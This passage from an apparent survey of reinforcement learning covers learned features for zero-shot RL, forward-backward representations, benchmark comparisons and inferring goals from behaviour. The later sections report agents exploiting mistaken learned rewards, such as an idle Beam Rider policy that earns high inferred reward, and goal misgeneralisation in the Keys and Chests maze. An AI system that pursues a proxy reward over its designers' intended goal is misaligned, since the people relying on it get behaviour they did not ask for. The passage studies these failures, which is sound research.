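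Laplacian eigenvectors, the slowly changing features discussed earlier, reached 74% on average and were the only one of the ten kinds of features to do well consistently. Inverse dynamics and next-state prediction did well on the walker and the cheetah but failed in the maze. Autoencoders, latent prediction and contrastive learning were also inconsistent. On the four-legged robot, many kinds did well, including the features of an untrained network.

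The learned features failed in the maze even though they contained the necessary information. The agent's state there is its position $(x, y)$, and Touati and colleagues believe that the encoders kept those coordinates. But as in the DoorKey example, no weighted sum of the coordinates can single out a point in the middle of the maze.

A better choice of features solves this problem without one entry per state. Suppose $n$ cells form a ring and the agent can step left or right. Touati and colleagues point out that two features are enough to reach any cell:

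$$\phi(s) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi s}{n}\right)$$

To reach cell $g$, use $\phi(g)$ as the weights. The reward then becomes

$$\phi(g)^\top\phi(s) = \cos\frac{2\pi (s-g)}{n},$$

which is highest at $g$ and falls evenly on both sides, so an agent that maximises it takes the shorter way round. This reward is a blurred version of "1 at $g$ and 0 elsewhere", but it leads to the same cell. On a two-dimensional grid, four such features can replace one entry for each of the $n^2$ cells. They cover rewards for reaching a single cell, which is only a small part of all possible rewards.

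### Forward-backward representations

The best method in the experiment did not take its features from a separate objective. *Forward-backward representations*, or FB, learn the features and their long-term use together. Let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the expected discounted number of future visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$. FB approximates it with two networks, $F$ and $B$:

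$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the frequency of $s'$ in the data, and the policy $\pi_z$ chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Neither network needs a reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method needs no second objective to learn basic features because it tracks future states directly.

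When someone specifies a reward $r$, its action values follow from adding up the rewards of future states:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\left[B(s')\,r(s')\right]$$

When $z = z_r$, the policy chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is its own action value for $r$. A policy that always chooses the best action according to its own true action values is optimal, so FB returns an optimal policy for any reward if the factorisation is exact.

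FB reached 81% of offline TD3's return on average across all tasks and datasets. The 85% in the abstract of Touati and colleagues is for one dataset, collected with an exploration method called RND. Both figures come from small, deterministic environments.

Touati and colleagues suggest that FB benefits from modelling many steps at once. The state of a physical system hardly changes in a single step, so one-step predictions barely distinguish one slow feature from another. For example, suppose one feature keeps 99% of its expected value after a step and another keeps 90%. Their one-step eigenvalues differ by a factor of 1.1. In $M^\pi$ with $\gamma = 0.98$, the eigenvalues are about 33 and 7.6, a factor of more than 4, so the learning signal gives a much clearer ranking of the two features.

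The limit on short lists of features also applies to FB. With a finite number of features, its exact guarantee covers only rewards in the linear span of $B$. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact factorisation in a finite environment needs at least as many features as state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

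A person can reduce how much FB has to learn by choosing the inputs to $B$. Touati and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which $F$ received images but $B$ received only the agent's position. This setup covers every reward that depends only on position, including nonlinear ones. In DoorKey, it would cover a reward for reaching the goal square but not one for holding the key, though $F$ could still use information about the key in computing how to reach the goal.

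### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that separates the two uses of features, with one encoder supplying the policy's input and another expressing rewards. A predictor takes the first encoder's output and estimates the discounted sum of the second encoder's features along a policy's future path. The method is therefore a form of latent prediction that covers many future steps and depends on the policy. In the paper's example, a robot in a building needs joint positions and velocities to move, but the building's layout might be enough to describe its task.

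The comparison covered eight methods on 65 tasks, with the same architecture and similar tuning for each method. The table shows the average return out of 1,000 on the Control Suite and the average success rate in percent on OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks. "State" means the agent received physical measurements such as joint positions.

| Features | Control Suite, state | Control Suite, pixels | OGBench, state | OGBench, pixels |
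|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| ICVF, a factorised model of future states | 619 | 439 | 30.9 | 25.2 |
| HILP, based on a learned distance between states | 620 | 391 | 38.0 | 32.6 |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39.0 | 39.9 |
| RLDP, latent prediction with a penalty for similar features | 610 | 526 | 27.1 | 39.1 |
| BYOL, latent prediction over one step | 619 | 514 | 26.4 | 40.3 |
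| BYOL-γ, latent prediction over many steps | 645 | 582 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38.0 | 41.3 |

RLDP comes from *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026). On the Control Suite, the eight methods performed similarly with state input. With pixel input, the Laplacian features lost half their return and TD-JEPA lost about 5%. The four latent-prediction methods ranked highest with pixels. An image contains far more information that an encoder could keep than a list of joint positions does, so the objective should matter most with pixel input.

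Zheng and colleagues found that earlier papers reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so they reimplemented seven methods from scratch and got a different ranking. The table compares the two papers' average returns with state input.

| Features | Walker, Bagatella and colleagues | Walker, Zheng and colleagues | Four-legged robot, Bagatella and colleagues | Four-legged robot, Zheng and colleagues |
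|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 770 | 228 | 635 | 462 |
| ICVF | 727 | 619 | 709 | 546 |
| HILP | 796 | 393 | 695 | 352 |
| FB | 812 | 400 | 596 | 246 |
| BYOL-γ | 786 | 227 | 683 | 496 |
| TD-JEPA | 785 | 316 | 691 | 461 |

On the walker, every method's score differs by more than 100 points between the two papers, while the scores of the six methods in the table span only 85 points in Bagatella and colleagues' results. Data, tuning and network design may all contribute to the gap between the papers. Bagatella and colleagues report that their shared protocol raised the pixel-based results of two earlier papers by factors of 1.3 and 2.4 without changing the objectives used to train the features. A lead of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that one objective finds better features.

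Zheng and colleagues also question whether FB converges. Its policies depend on $F$, and $F$ predicts what those policies will do, so each keeps changing the target for the other. In an environment with only three states and three actions, FB's model of future states still had an error of about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, *one-step FB*, models only the policy that collected the data, and its errors fell below $10^{-6}$ on the same problem.

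One-step FB scored 645 on the four-legged robot, compared with 246 for FB, but did slightly worse than FB on the walker. One-step FB is simpler, but it improves on the behaviour in the data only once, so it may not be able to learn tasks that need several rounds of improvement.

*SUAF* (2026) reverses part of this result. It scores agents in small finite environments, with 0 meaning no improvement on the policy that collected the data and 1 meaning an optimal policy. In one set of tasks, Laplacian features, the most reliable separate features in 2023, scored 0.01, while TD-JEPA scored 0.99, FB 0.93 and one-step FB 0.60. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) reports that a sparse version of TD-JEPA outperformed the original framework in every domain tested and the other established methods in most. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) still counts FB and methods based on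 successor features as the state of the art.

No method is clearly best, but two findings recur. Laplacian features no longer look like a safe default. Methods that predict many steps ahead tend to do better than one-step latent prediction, as BYOL-γ did in all four averages that Bagatella and colleagues report.

Tasks with movable objects are closer to the problem of the key. With state input and two cubes to move, Bagatella and colleagues found that HILP succeeded in 20% of trials, while no other method exceeded 5%. With one cube, Zheng and colleagues found that HILP succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 13% for the next best method. HILP explicitly learns a distance between states, and moving a cube may take many steps even though it changes only a few of the measurements. In both papers, HILP's advantage disappeared when the agents worked from pixels.

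Larger applications add information about which behaviour is useful. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses FB to control a humanoid robot and adds a term that keeps the policies close to recorded human movements. The recordings contain no rewards, but they show people moving with a purpose, so they steer the method towards behaviour that people are likely to ask for.

### Why returns are indirect evidence about features

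Pretraining can raise an agent's return by making learning easier, even if the final features contain nothing new. Bagatella and colleagues tested this on pixel-based tasks by continuing to train pretrained agents with the reward. These agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch, but both reached about the same final performance, so the reward alone was enough to teach a network what it needed. The pretrained agents also started with a policy and a value estimate, so the encoder may account for only part of the faster learning. Agents with a frozen encoder often learned just as well, which is better evidence about the features.

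A short training budget makes this problem worse. Li and colleagues measured performance after 100,000 steps, so their scores reflect both how well an agent can eventually perform and how fast it learns. Speed matters most in many applications, but an agent that learns faster does not necessarily have features that represent the task better.

An agent can also earn a high return when its features omit something the task requires. Suppose a DoorKey grid is the same in every episode, and the features give the agent's position and heading and the state of the door, but nothing about the key. Picking up the key doesn't change these features, so a policy that always chooses "pick up" in front of the key would keep choosing it after the agent has the key. But if the policy chooses "pick up" with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns towards the door, the agent gets the key in 90% of episodes, then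 wastes an average of nine steps before turning. As long as the rest of its route never repeats a position and heading, it then opens the door and reaches the goal. The omission would be hard to detect from the return. Such a policy would be much harder to find if the layout changed in every episode.

Low returns are just as ambiguous, because an agent with perfect features will still score zero in DoorKey if it never happens to carry the key to the door and so never receives a reward to learn from. Fixed datasets give every method the same experience, but no method can learn from events missing from the data. In the study by Touati and colleagues, offline TD3 did badly on the four-legged robot with one of the three datasets. Expressing scores as a percentage of TD3's return allows for this, but a method can then score highly by matching a poor policy.

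The low returns in the maze had a different cause. The features probably included the agent's position, but the method could not express the goal as a weighted sum of the features.

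## Inferring goals through learned features

Touati and colleagues knew the reward in the maze, so they could tell that the features had failed to represent it. Someone inferring a goal from behaviour doesn't know the reward and so cannot check this. The search over $\theta$ always returns some weights, which give the best explanation that $\phi$ allows, even when $\phi$ cannot represent the true goal.

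### Matching feature totals and scoring actions

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from demonstrations, and most methods use them in one of two ways.

*Feature matching* compares totals. Let $\psi^E$ be the discounted sum of features that the demonstrator collects from the start of an episode, and $\psi^\pi$ the same sum for a learner. With a linear reward, the gap between their returns is

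$$\theta^\top(\psi^E - \psi^\pi) \;\le\; \lVert\theta\rVert\,\lVert\psi^E - \psi^\pi\rVert.$$

A learner with the same feature totals as the demonstrator therefore earns the same return under every reward in the span of $\phi$, so there is no need to identify which of those rewards the demonstrator had in mind.

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, turn this into a simple training rule. At each stage they use the difference $\psi^E - \psi^\pi$ as the weight vector, because it makes the gap largest among all vectors of a given length. The learner then improves under that reward, and the weights change as it improves.

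The DoorKey episode from earlier shows how this works. Its totals for holding the key, having the door open and standing on the goal square were (4.23, 2.69, 0.43). Count nine steps in every case:

1. A learner that never picks up the key has totals of zero. The weights equal the demonstrator's totals, so holding the key pays most.
2. Once the learner picks up the key on time but does nothing else, the weights become (0, 2.69, 0.43), and opening the door pays most.
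3. Once it also opens the door on time, the weights are (0, 0, 0.43), and only the goal square pays.
4. When it reaches the goal on time, the weights are zero and training stops.

The learner behaves like the demonstrator, but the result does not show that the demonstrator cared only about the goal square. The method also depends on that third entry in $\phi$. If $\phi$ records only the key and the door, a learner can open the door at step 5, walk into the wrong corner and match both totals exactly while receiving no true reward.

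The other approach scores individual actions. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, give the standard Boltzmann-rational model:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,b)\right)}$$

Here $Q^*_\theta$ is the optimal action value for the reward $\theta^\top\phi$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes almost certain. The observer multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions and finds the $\theta$ that maximizes the product. A Bayesian observer also multiplies by a prior over $\theta$ and keeps the whole distribution instead of a single estimate.

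Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning connects the two approaches. As in Deep RLSP, the gradient of its log-likelihood is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones, so it is zero when the totals match. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the fitted policy as one that imitates the demonstrator with respect to the features and is otherwise as random as possible.

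### When the door and an empty cell have similar codes

If $\phi$ gives the purple door and an empty cell the same code, both get the same reward under every $\theta$. Even if Alice walked past the cell to the door a thousand times, the fitted reward would be the same for both. A robot that acted on this reward would stop at whichever was nearer.

This can happen with sensible features. In the earlier example of two rooms joined by a doorway, the two far cells of the left room had identical values in both slow features. Another feature separates them, but its $\lambda$ is 1.5, compared with 0.12 and 0.77 for the two in the table, so a method that favours slow features would drop it first.

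A neural network seldom gives two different inputs exactly the same code, so a near tie is more likely in practice. Let the empty cell have the code (1, 0) and the door (1, 0.01). The difference in reward is

$$\theta^\top\phi(\text{door}) - \theta^\top\phi(\text{cell}) = 0.01\,\theta_2.$$

$\theta_2$ must be 100 for the door to be worth 1 more than the cell. The feature function can express this goal, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples could find such a weight. But goal inference usually limits the size of the weights, because a few demonstrations provide little information about the overall scale of a reward. For example, Brown and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which would make the largest possible difference in value between the door and the cell 0.01.

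A softer limit has a similar effect. Suppose Alice chooses between the door and the cell 20 times, always picks the door, and collects the reward once per trip. Take $\beta = 1$ and a Gaussian prior on $\theta_2$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable weight is the one that maximises

$$20 \ln \sigma(0.01\,\theta_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2.$$

After these 20 choices, the most probable weight is about 0.1, which makes the door worth only 0.001 more than the cell. If the door's code were (1, 1), the same choices would give a weight of about 2.1 and an equal difference in reward. With the original codes, Alice would have to choose the door about 37,000 times in a row before the most probable weight reached 100.

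Increasing $\beta$ does not help, because it also magnifies every other difference in reward. Rescaling the features helps in some cases. Touati and colleagues, for example, train forward-backward representations with an added term that pushes the features towards equal variance and no correlation. If the second entry differs by at most 0.01 between any two states, such rescaling widens the gap between door and cell. But if that entry ranges from −1 to 1 across the rest of the room, its variance is already large, and the gap stays small.

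### Many rewards for one behaviour

Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and better features cannot remove this ambiguity. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration by an optimal agent. A Boltzmann-rational model excludes this reward, because under the model an agent with zero reward would act randomly. But the model cannot distinguish a reward $r$ with reliability $\beta$ from $2r$ with reliability $\beta/2$, since only the product of reward and reliability affects the probabilities. It also cannot distinguish an agent that pursues $r$ from one that tries to minimise $-r$, unless the observer assumes that people generally try to get what they want.

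A less obvious family of alternatives comes from *potential shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add the following amount to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$r'(s,s') = r(s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the extra terms cancel over a whole episode. Each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels with the $-\Phi(s')$ from the next step, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no action can affect.

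In DoorKey, let $\Phi$ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped reward adds 0.9 for picking up the key, −0.1 for each step spent carrying it and −1 for the step that ends the episode. In the nine-step episode, these additions come to 0.729, −0.299 and −0.430 after discounting, which sum to zero. An observer who inferred this reward would conclude that picking up keys is one of the agent's goals, and no demonstration in DoorKey could show that this is wrong.

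Methods that restrict the reward to a function of the state exclude this example, because it depends on both the old state and the new one. Other ambiguities remain. For example, an agent might get 1 on the goal square and 0.01 for each step with the door open. Waiting beside the open door forever would earn a discounted total of only 0.1, so in a small grid this agent takes the same route as one rewarded only for reaching the goal. The two agents would behave differently if the environment changed, for instance to a grid with no goal square. The first would still fetch the key and open the door, while the second would have no reason to do anything.

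Adding features to $\phi$ makes it more likely that $\phi$ can express the true reward, but it also allows more false rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. Using one feature per state rules out no rewards, which is why Deep RLSP could not use that encoding.

### Atari rewards from self-supervised features

Bayesian inference works well when someone supplies the right features. Brown and colleagues tested their method, Bayesian REX, in 6×6 gridworlds with four binary features that were known to determine the reward. The rewards it inferred from 20 random trajectories, ranked from worst to best, led to policies that fell 0.006 short of optimal on average. With two ranked trajectories, the average shortfall was 1.779.

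For Atari games they had to learn the features. They also had to change the likelihood, because computing $Q^*_\theta$ for a single candidate $\theta$ would have meant training an agent for more than ten hours. Bayesian REX instead compares demonstrations in pairs. If $\Phi_i$ is the sum of $\phi$ over demonstration $i$, the probability of preferring $j$ to $i$ is

$$P(i \prec j \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi_j)}{\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi_i) + \exp(\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi_j)}.$$

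With $\phi$ frozen, the sums never change. A laptop could therefore draw 100,000 samples of $\theta$ from 66 preferences in about five minutes.

Brown and colleagues trained the 64-feature encoder on the 12 demonstrations with four self-supervised losses: inverse dynamics, forward prediction, a VAE loss and predicting the number of steps between two frames. They chose this mixture so that each loss would make up for gaps in the others. Forward prediction, for example, captures short-term changes in the environment that inverse dynamics can ignore. Apart from the VAE's decoder, each prediction used a single layer on top of the features, which encourages the encoder to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

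A fifth loss trained the encoder to predict which of two demonstrations was better, so the features were not purely self-supervised. The encoder trained on all five losses gave better results than one trained only on preferences or only on the self-supervised losses.

The table shows the true game scores of agents trained on the inferred rewards, averaged over 30 games. The score and number of lives were hidden in the demonstrations. "Mean" and "most probable" are two ways of choosing one reward from the distribution. T-REX is an earlier method that learns a single reward network from the same rankings.

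| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, most probable | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1332 | 5505 | 5870 | 3336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1119 | 961 | 1033 | 370 |

With the mean reward, the agent beat the best demonstration in all five games, so the features held enough information to extrapolate from poor play to better play. An earlier version of the method, in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), used 65 features learned from preferences alone. With the most probable reward, its agents also beat the best demonstration, except in Seaquest, where the later version beat the demonstration by only six points.

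A high score doesn't prove the inferred reward is right. Brown and colleagues noticed that better players also survived longer, and suspected that the inferred reward might simply add a small amount for every frame. They tested this in Beam Rider with a policy that never acts. The game ran until the emulator stopped it after 99,994 steps, with a true score of 0. Under the inferred reward, the policy's expected return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents, which had a true score of 2587. The idle policy received about a nineteenth as much inferred reward per step as that agent, but it lasted about 34 times as long.

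The full distribution over $\theta$ showed that the idle policy was risky, which the average did not. The 5th percentile of the idle policy's return was −1557, compared with 31.5 for the partly trained agent, so some plausible rewards penalized idling heavily.

In Breakout, a policy that never released the ball also scored 0, but its expected return of 41.2 was again higher than that of any partly trained agent. Brown and colleagues then added two ranked demonstrations, with this policy as the worst and a very good player as the best, and ran the inference again. The idle policy's expected return fell to −5.0. Sampling new weights was enough to correct the ranking, so the features could already express the difference between playing and idling. This suggests that the error came from the original demonstrations, which gave no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

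Human demonstrations of Beam Rider provided another test. Bayesian REX gave an expected return of 12.4 for good play, 10.7 for bad play, 8.4 for a player who moved and fired but tried not to hit any enemies, and 6.6 for a player who never shot and sought out enemy fire. The true scores have the same order. All four recordings were 1,000 steps long, so survival time could not explain the ranking.

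### Features from earlier tasks

An agent can also learn $\phi$ by practising other tasks first. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) trained an agent on several rewards in the same environment and required one shared $\phi$ to predict all of them, with a separate weight vector for each. Given demonstrations of a new goal, their method, BASIS, starts from the average of the old weights and adjusts the weights and successor features to fit the demonstrated actions. BASIS is not self-supervised, because its features come from rewards, but it shows how much goal inference can improve when someone chooses those rewards to suit the likely goals.

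In one MiniGrid-based environment, the agent first learned to collect one type of fruit per task. The demonstrator then collected 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green. With 10,000 demonstrations, the BASIS policy fell 15 short of the expert's reward of 40, the smallest shortfall of any method. BASIS passed the other methods' final results with less than a third of the data. It also predicted the demonstrator's reward more accurately after 100 demonstrations than the others did after 1,000.

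A motorway simulation gave similar results. The demonstrator preferred the left lane, and BASIS stayed in it 80% of the time. IQ-Learn, an imitation method without the earlier practice, did so 60% of the time, and two other methods showed no clear preference.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested their method without the practice phase, and it did worse in all three environments. It still matched or beat the rival methods in the fruit and motorway tasks, but did poorly in the more complex roundabout task. The benefit of practice there may come from $\phi$, the successor features or both, because the practice phase supplied both.

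The fruit task suits the method because if $\phi$ can express a reward for each colour, it can also express any weighted mixture of them. A preference for fruit near a particular wall might lie outside the span of $\phi$, however much the agent had practised. Abdulhai and colleagues say the main limitation is that someone must design practice tasks relevant to what the demonstrator will want.

### Imitating from reward-free features

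Jain and colleagues do not use practice rewards. Their learner trains $\phi$ on its own experience while it tries to match the demonstrator's feature totals. They acknowledge that, without privileged information, there is generally no guarantee that such features will span the demonstrator's reward. They expect features that distinguish many behaviours to be rich enough, and rely on experiments to support this.

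The learner received one demonstration of each of ten DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with states but no actions. Its average normalised return was 16% higher than that of the competing methods. This is good evidence that the features supported imitation, but weaker evidence that they expressed the reward. A learner that matches how a walker moves its legs will also move forwards, even if no weighted sum of the features equals forward speed.

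Forward-backward representations offer a faster route, since the policies already exist before the demonstration arrives and the observer only has to choose $z$. The formula for a known reward suggests a simple rule. If the reward of a state is its frequency in the demonstration divided by its frequency in the training data, then

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{demonstration}}\left[B(s)\right].$$

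The observer averages $B$ over the demonstrated states and runs the corresponding policy. This is similar to AverageFeatures, which rewarded states for resembling the observed one, and it has the same weakness of treating everything the demonstrator passed through as desirable, including carpet crossed only to reach the door.

*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) credits Pirotta and colleagues with showing in 2023 that a single demonstration can prompt a forward-backward agent. It also notes that these agents had until then worked only on toy problems and relatively simple locomotion, with data from undirected exploration. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) considers environments whose dynamics change. The forward network $F$ predicts the future under the dynamics of its training data, so after such a change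 even a correctly inferred $z$ may select the wrong behaviour.

### Rewards that track the wrong feature

A network with access to every relevant feature can still rely on the wrong one. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made reward learning as easy as they could. They trained a network to predict the true reward at each step of an expert's recorded behaviour, so uncertainty about the expert's preferences or rationality could not interfere.

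In Michaud and colleagues' gridworld, a goal block appeared in one of two corners, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The network predicted rewards accurately, but when they measured how strongly each pixel affected its output, they found that it hardly used the frame before the move, which shows where the goal is. They suspected that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if not.

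Tests on hand-made images confirmed this. With no goal block, the network predicted a reward close to 1. With two goal blocks and the agent covering one, it predicted about 0. With many goal blocks, the prediction was strongly negative. In the training data, "the agent is on the goal" and "no goal is visible" always coincided, so no amount of similar data could have separated them. DoorKey's whole-grid observation allows the same shortcut, because the agent's tile replaces the goal's when the agent stands on the goal.

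In a version with goals in both corners, agents trained on the faulty reward still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the real one. The faulty reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. But Michaud and colleagues describe an environment where the reward would fail completely. If touching some object removed all the goal blocks, the agent would head for that object.

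Michaud and colleagues also found a shortcut in one of two Atari games. In Seaquest, blurring the score display changed the predicted reward more consistently than blurring any other part of the screen. The display changes at the moment the player scores, so the network could detect a reward without recognising anything else in the game. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, and the network relied mainly on the ball. When they removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, while the Breakout predictions stayed the same.

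Rewards learned from preferences fail in a similar way. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that distractor features, noise in the stated preferences and partial observability of the state can each worsen the problem. Partial observability resembles a $\phi$ that lacks an entry. If the network cannot observe what people prefer, it can still lower its loss by rewarding something that correlates with it.

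The error becomes visible when the agent optimises the reward. Tien and colleagues observed that training on a misidentified reward drives the agent away from the situations in the training data, towards states with high predicted reward and low true reward. The idle policy in Beam Rider is an example, since no demonstrator had stayed idle for 99,994 steps. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem *reward confusion*, meaning that the learned reward depends on a spurious correlation in the data.

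### How far behaviour looks goal-directed

Instead of asking which goal an agent has, one can ask how well any goal explains what it does. MacDermott and colleagues developed a measure of this, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a known utility function $U$, which plays the part of a reward, and a problem with the same set of actions $A$ at every step, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{U,\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

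The policy $\pi_{U,\beta}$ models a Boltzmann-like agent that pursues $U$ with reliability $\beta$. MEG measures how much better this model, with the best-fitting $\beta$, predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does. Fitting $\beta$ makes the result independent of the scale of $U$, unlike inserting $U$ directly into the usual formula for inverse reinforcement learning. Because $\beta$ can be negative, an agent that reliably avoids an outcome is considered as goal-directed as one that seeks it.

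MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. For a utility that values getting the cheese, the best model also goes towards it 80% of the time, and

$$\mathrm{MEG} = 0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

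When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score within a class of candidate functions, so it depends heavily on that class. Suppose the observer considers only utilities over the mouse's final position, left or right. Even the perfect mouse then has an MEG of 0, because it goes left half the time and right half the time, and no preference for a position predicts its choices better than a coin toss. Adding "the mouse has the cheese" to the variables raises the same mouse's MEG to 0.69.

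The class of utility functions can also be too broad. MacDermott and colleagues note that if it includes every utility function over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always say that the agent wanted to do what it did. They therefore regard MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score does not show that the agent has no goal.

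The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid with a goal, a row of cliff squares and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. For the unknown-utility version, the candidate utility functions were all the functions of the state that a small neural network could represent. As the agent made more random moves, its MEG fell towards zero under both the true reward and the best candidate, as it should.

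In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the true reward fell because more policies now did well by accident, but the score for the best candidate utility stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. Searching a flexible class of utilities had therefore produced a goal narrower than the one the agent was pursuing.

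A related theorem is that if some intermediate variables carry all the influence of an agent's decisions on an outcome, the decisions look at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. In DoorKey, the agent's first ten actions can affect whether it reaches the goal only through the state at step 10. Those ten actions therefore provide at least as much evidence that the agent was pursuing that state, with the key in hand and the door open, as that it was pursuing the goal. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough.

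### Choosing from a list of goals

*Goal recognition* avoids the search for weights by starting with a list of possible goals and finding the one that best explains a few observed steps. A standard approach trains a separate agent for each goal and compares these agents' choices with the observed ones. This works badly if the observed agent has habits that the trained agents lack.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) replaces the trained agents with policies learned by imitation. It fits one policy per candidate goal to demonstrations from an agent pursuing that goal, using behavioural cloning, GAIL or AIRL, an adversarial method that also learns a reward. To recognise a goal, it compares each policy's predicted actions with the observed ones and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error.

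One MiniGrid experiment had two goals, in the upper and lower corners of the far side of a room. The agent could reach either by several equally short routes, but it always went north first for the upper goal and east first for the lower one. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly after 20% to 40% of the route. The comparison method, GRAQL, learns action values for each goal and converts them into a Boltzmann-like policy. Its F1 score was between about 0.3 and 0.5, because an eastward step is equally good for both goals and so doesn't help GRAQL distinguish them. The features were adequate here, and the errors came from GRAQL's model of how the agent chooses.

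The next table gives F1 scores with six candidate goals. In the "extra turns" rows, the agent turned round needlessly before each action but followed the same path.

| Behaviour and share of route observed | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Extra turns, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
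| Extra turns, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAQL's performance fell much more than that of the imitation-learning methods when the agent behaved inefficiently. The smaller differences are weak evidence because each condition had only ten recognition tasks. When the agent made extra turns and 30% of its route was observed, the standard deviation was 0.26 for GRAQL and 0.17 for behavioural cloning. GRAIL also needed demonstrations of each goal by an agent with the same habits (seven per goal in MiniGrid), whereas GRAQL learned from rewards through trial and error.

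Elhadad and colleagues used only the agent's position and heading as input in these MiniGrid tasks. They did not test images, so no encoder could have lost information. They also listed the candidate goals in advance, much as Shah and colleagues wrote an entry for each door. This removes the problem of expressing the goal, provided that the list is complete. GRAIL always returns the best match on the list, so if the agent is heading for a place that is not one of the six listed, GRAIL will still return one of those six.

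## What trained agents show about keys, doors and goals

An agent trained with a reward may pursue a goal that its designers would never have considered. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to teach. Tasks with keys are a natural place to look for this, because many of them require a key but give no reward for holding one.

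### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a maze called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys and uses up one for each chest it opens, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The extra trips delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

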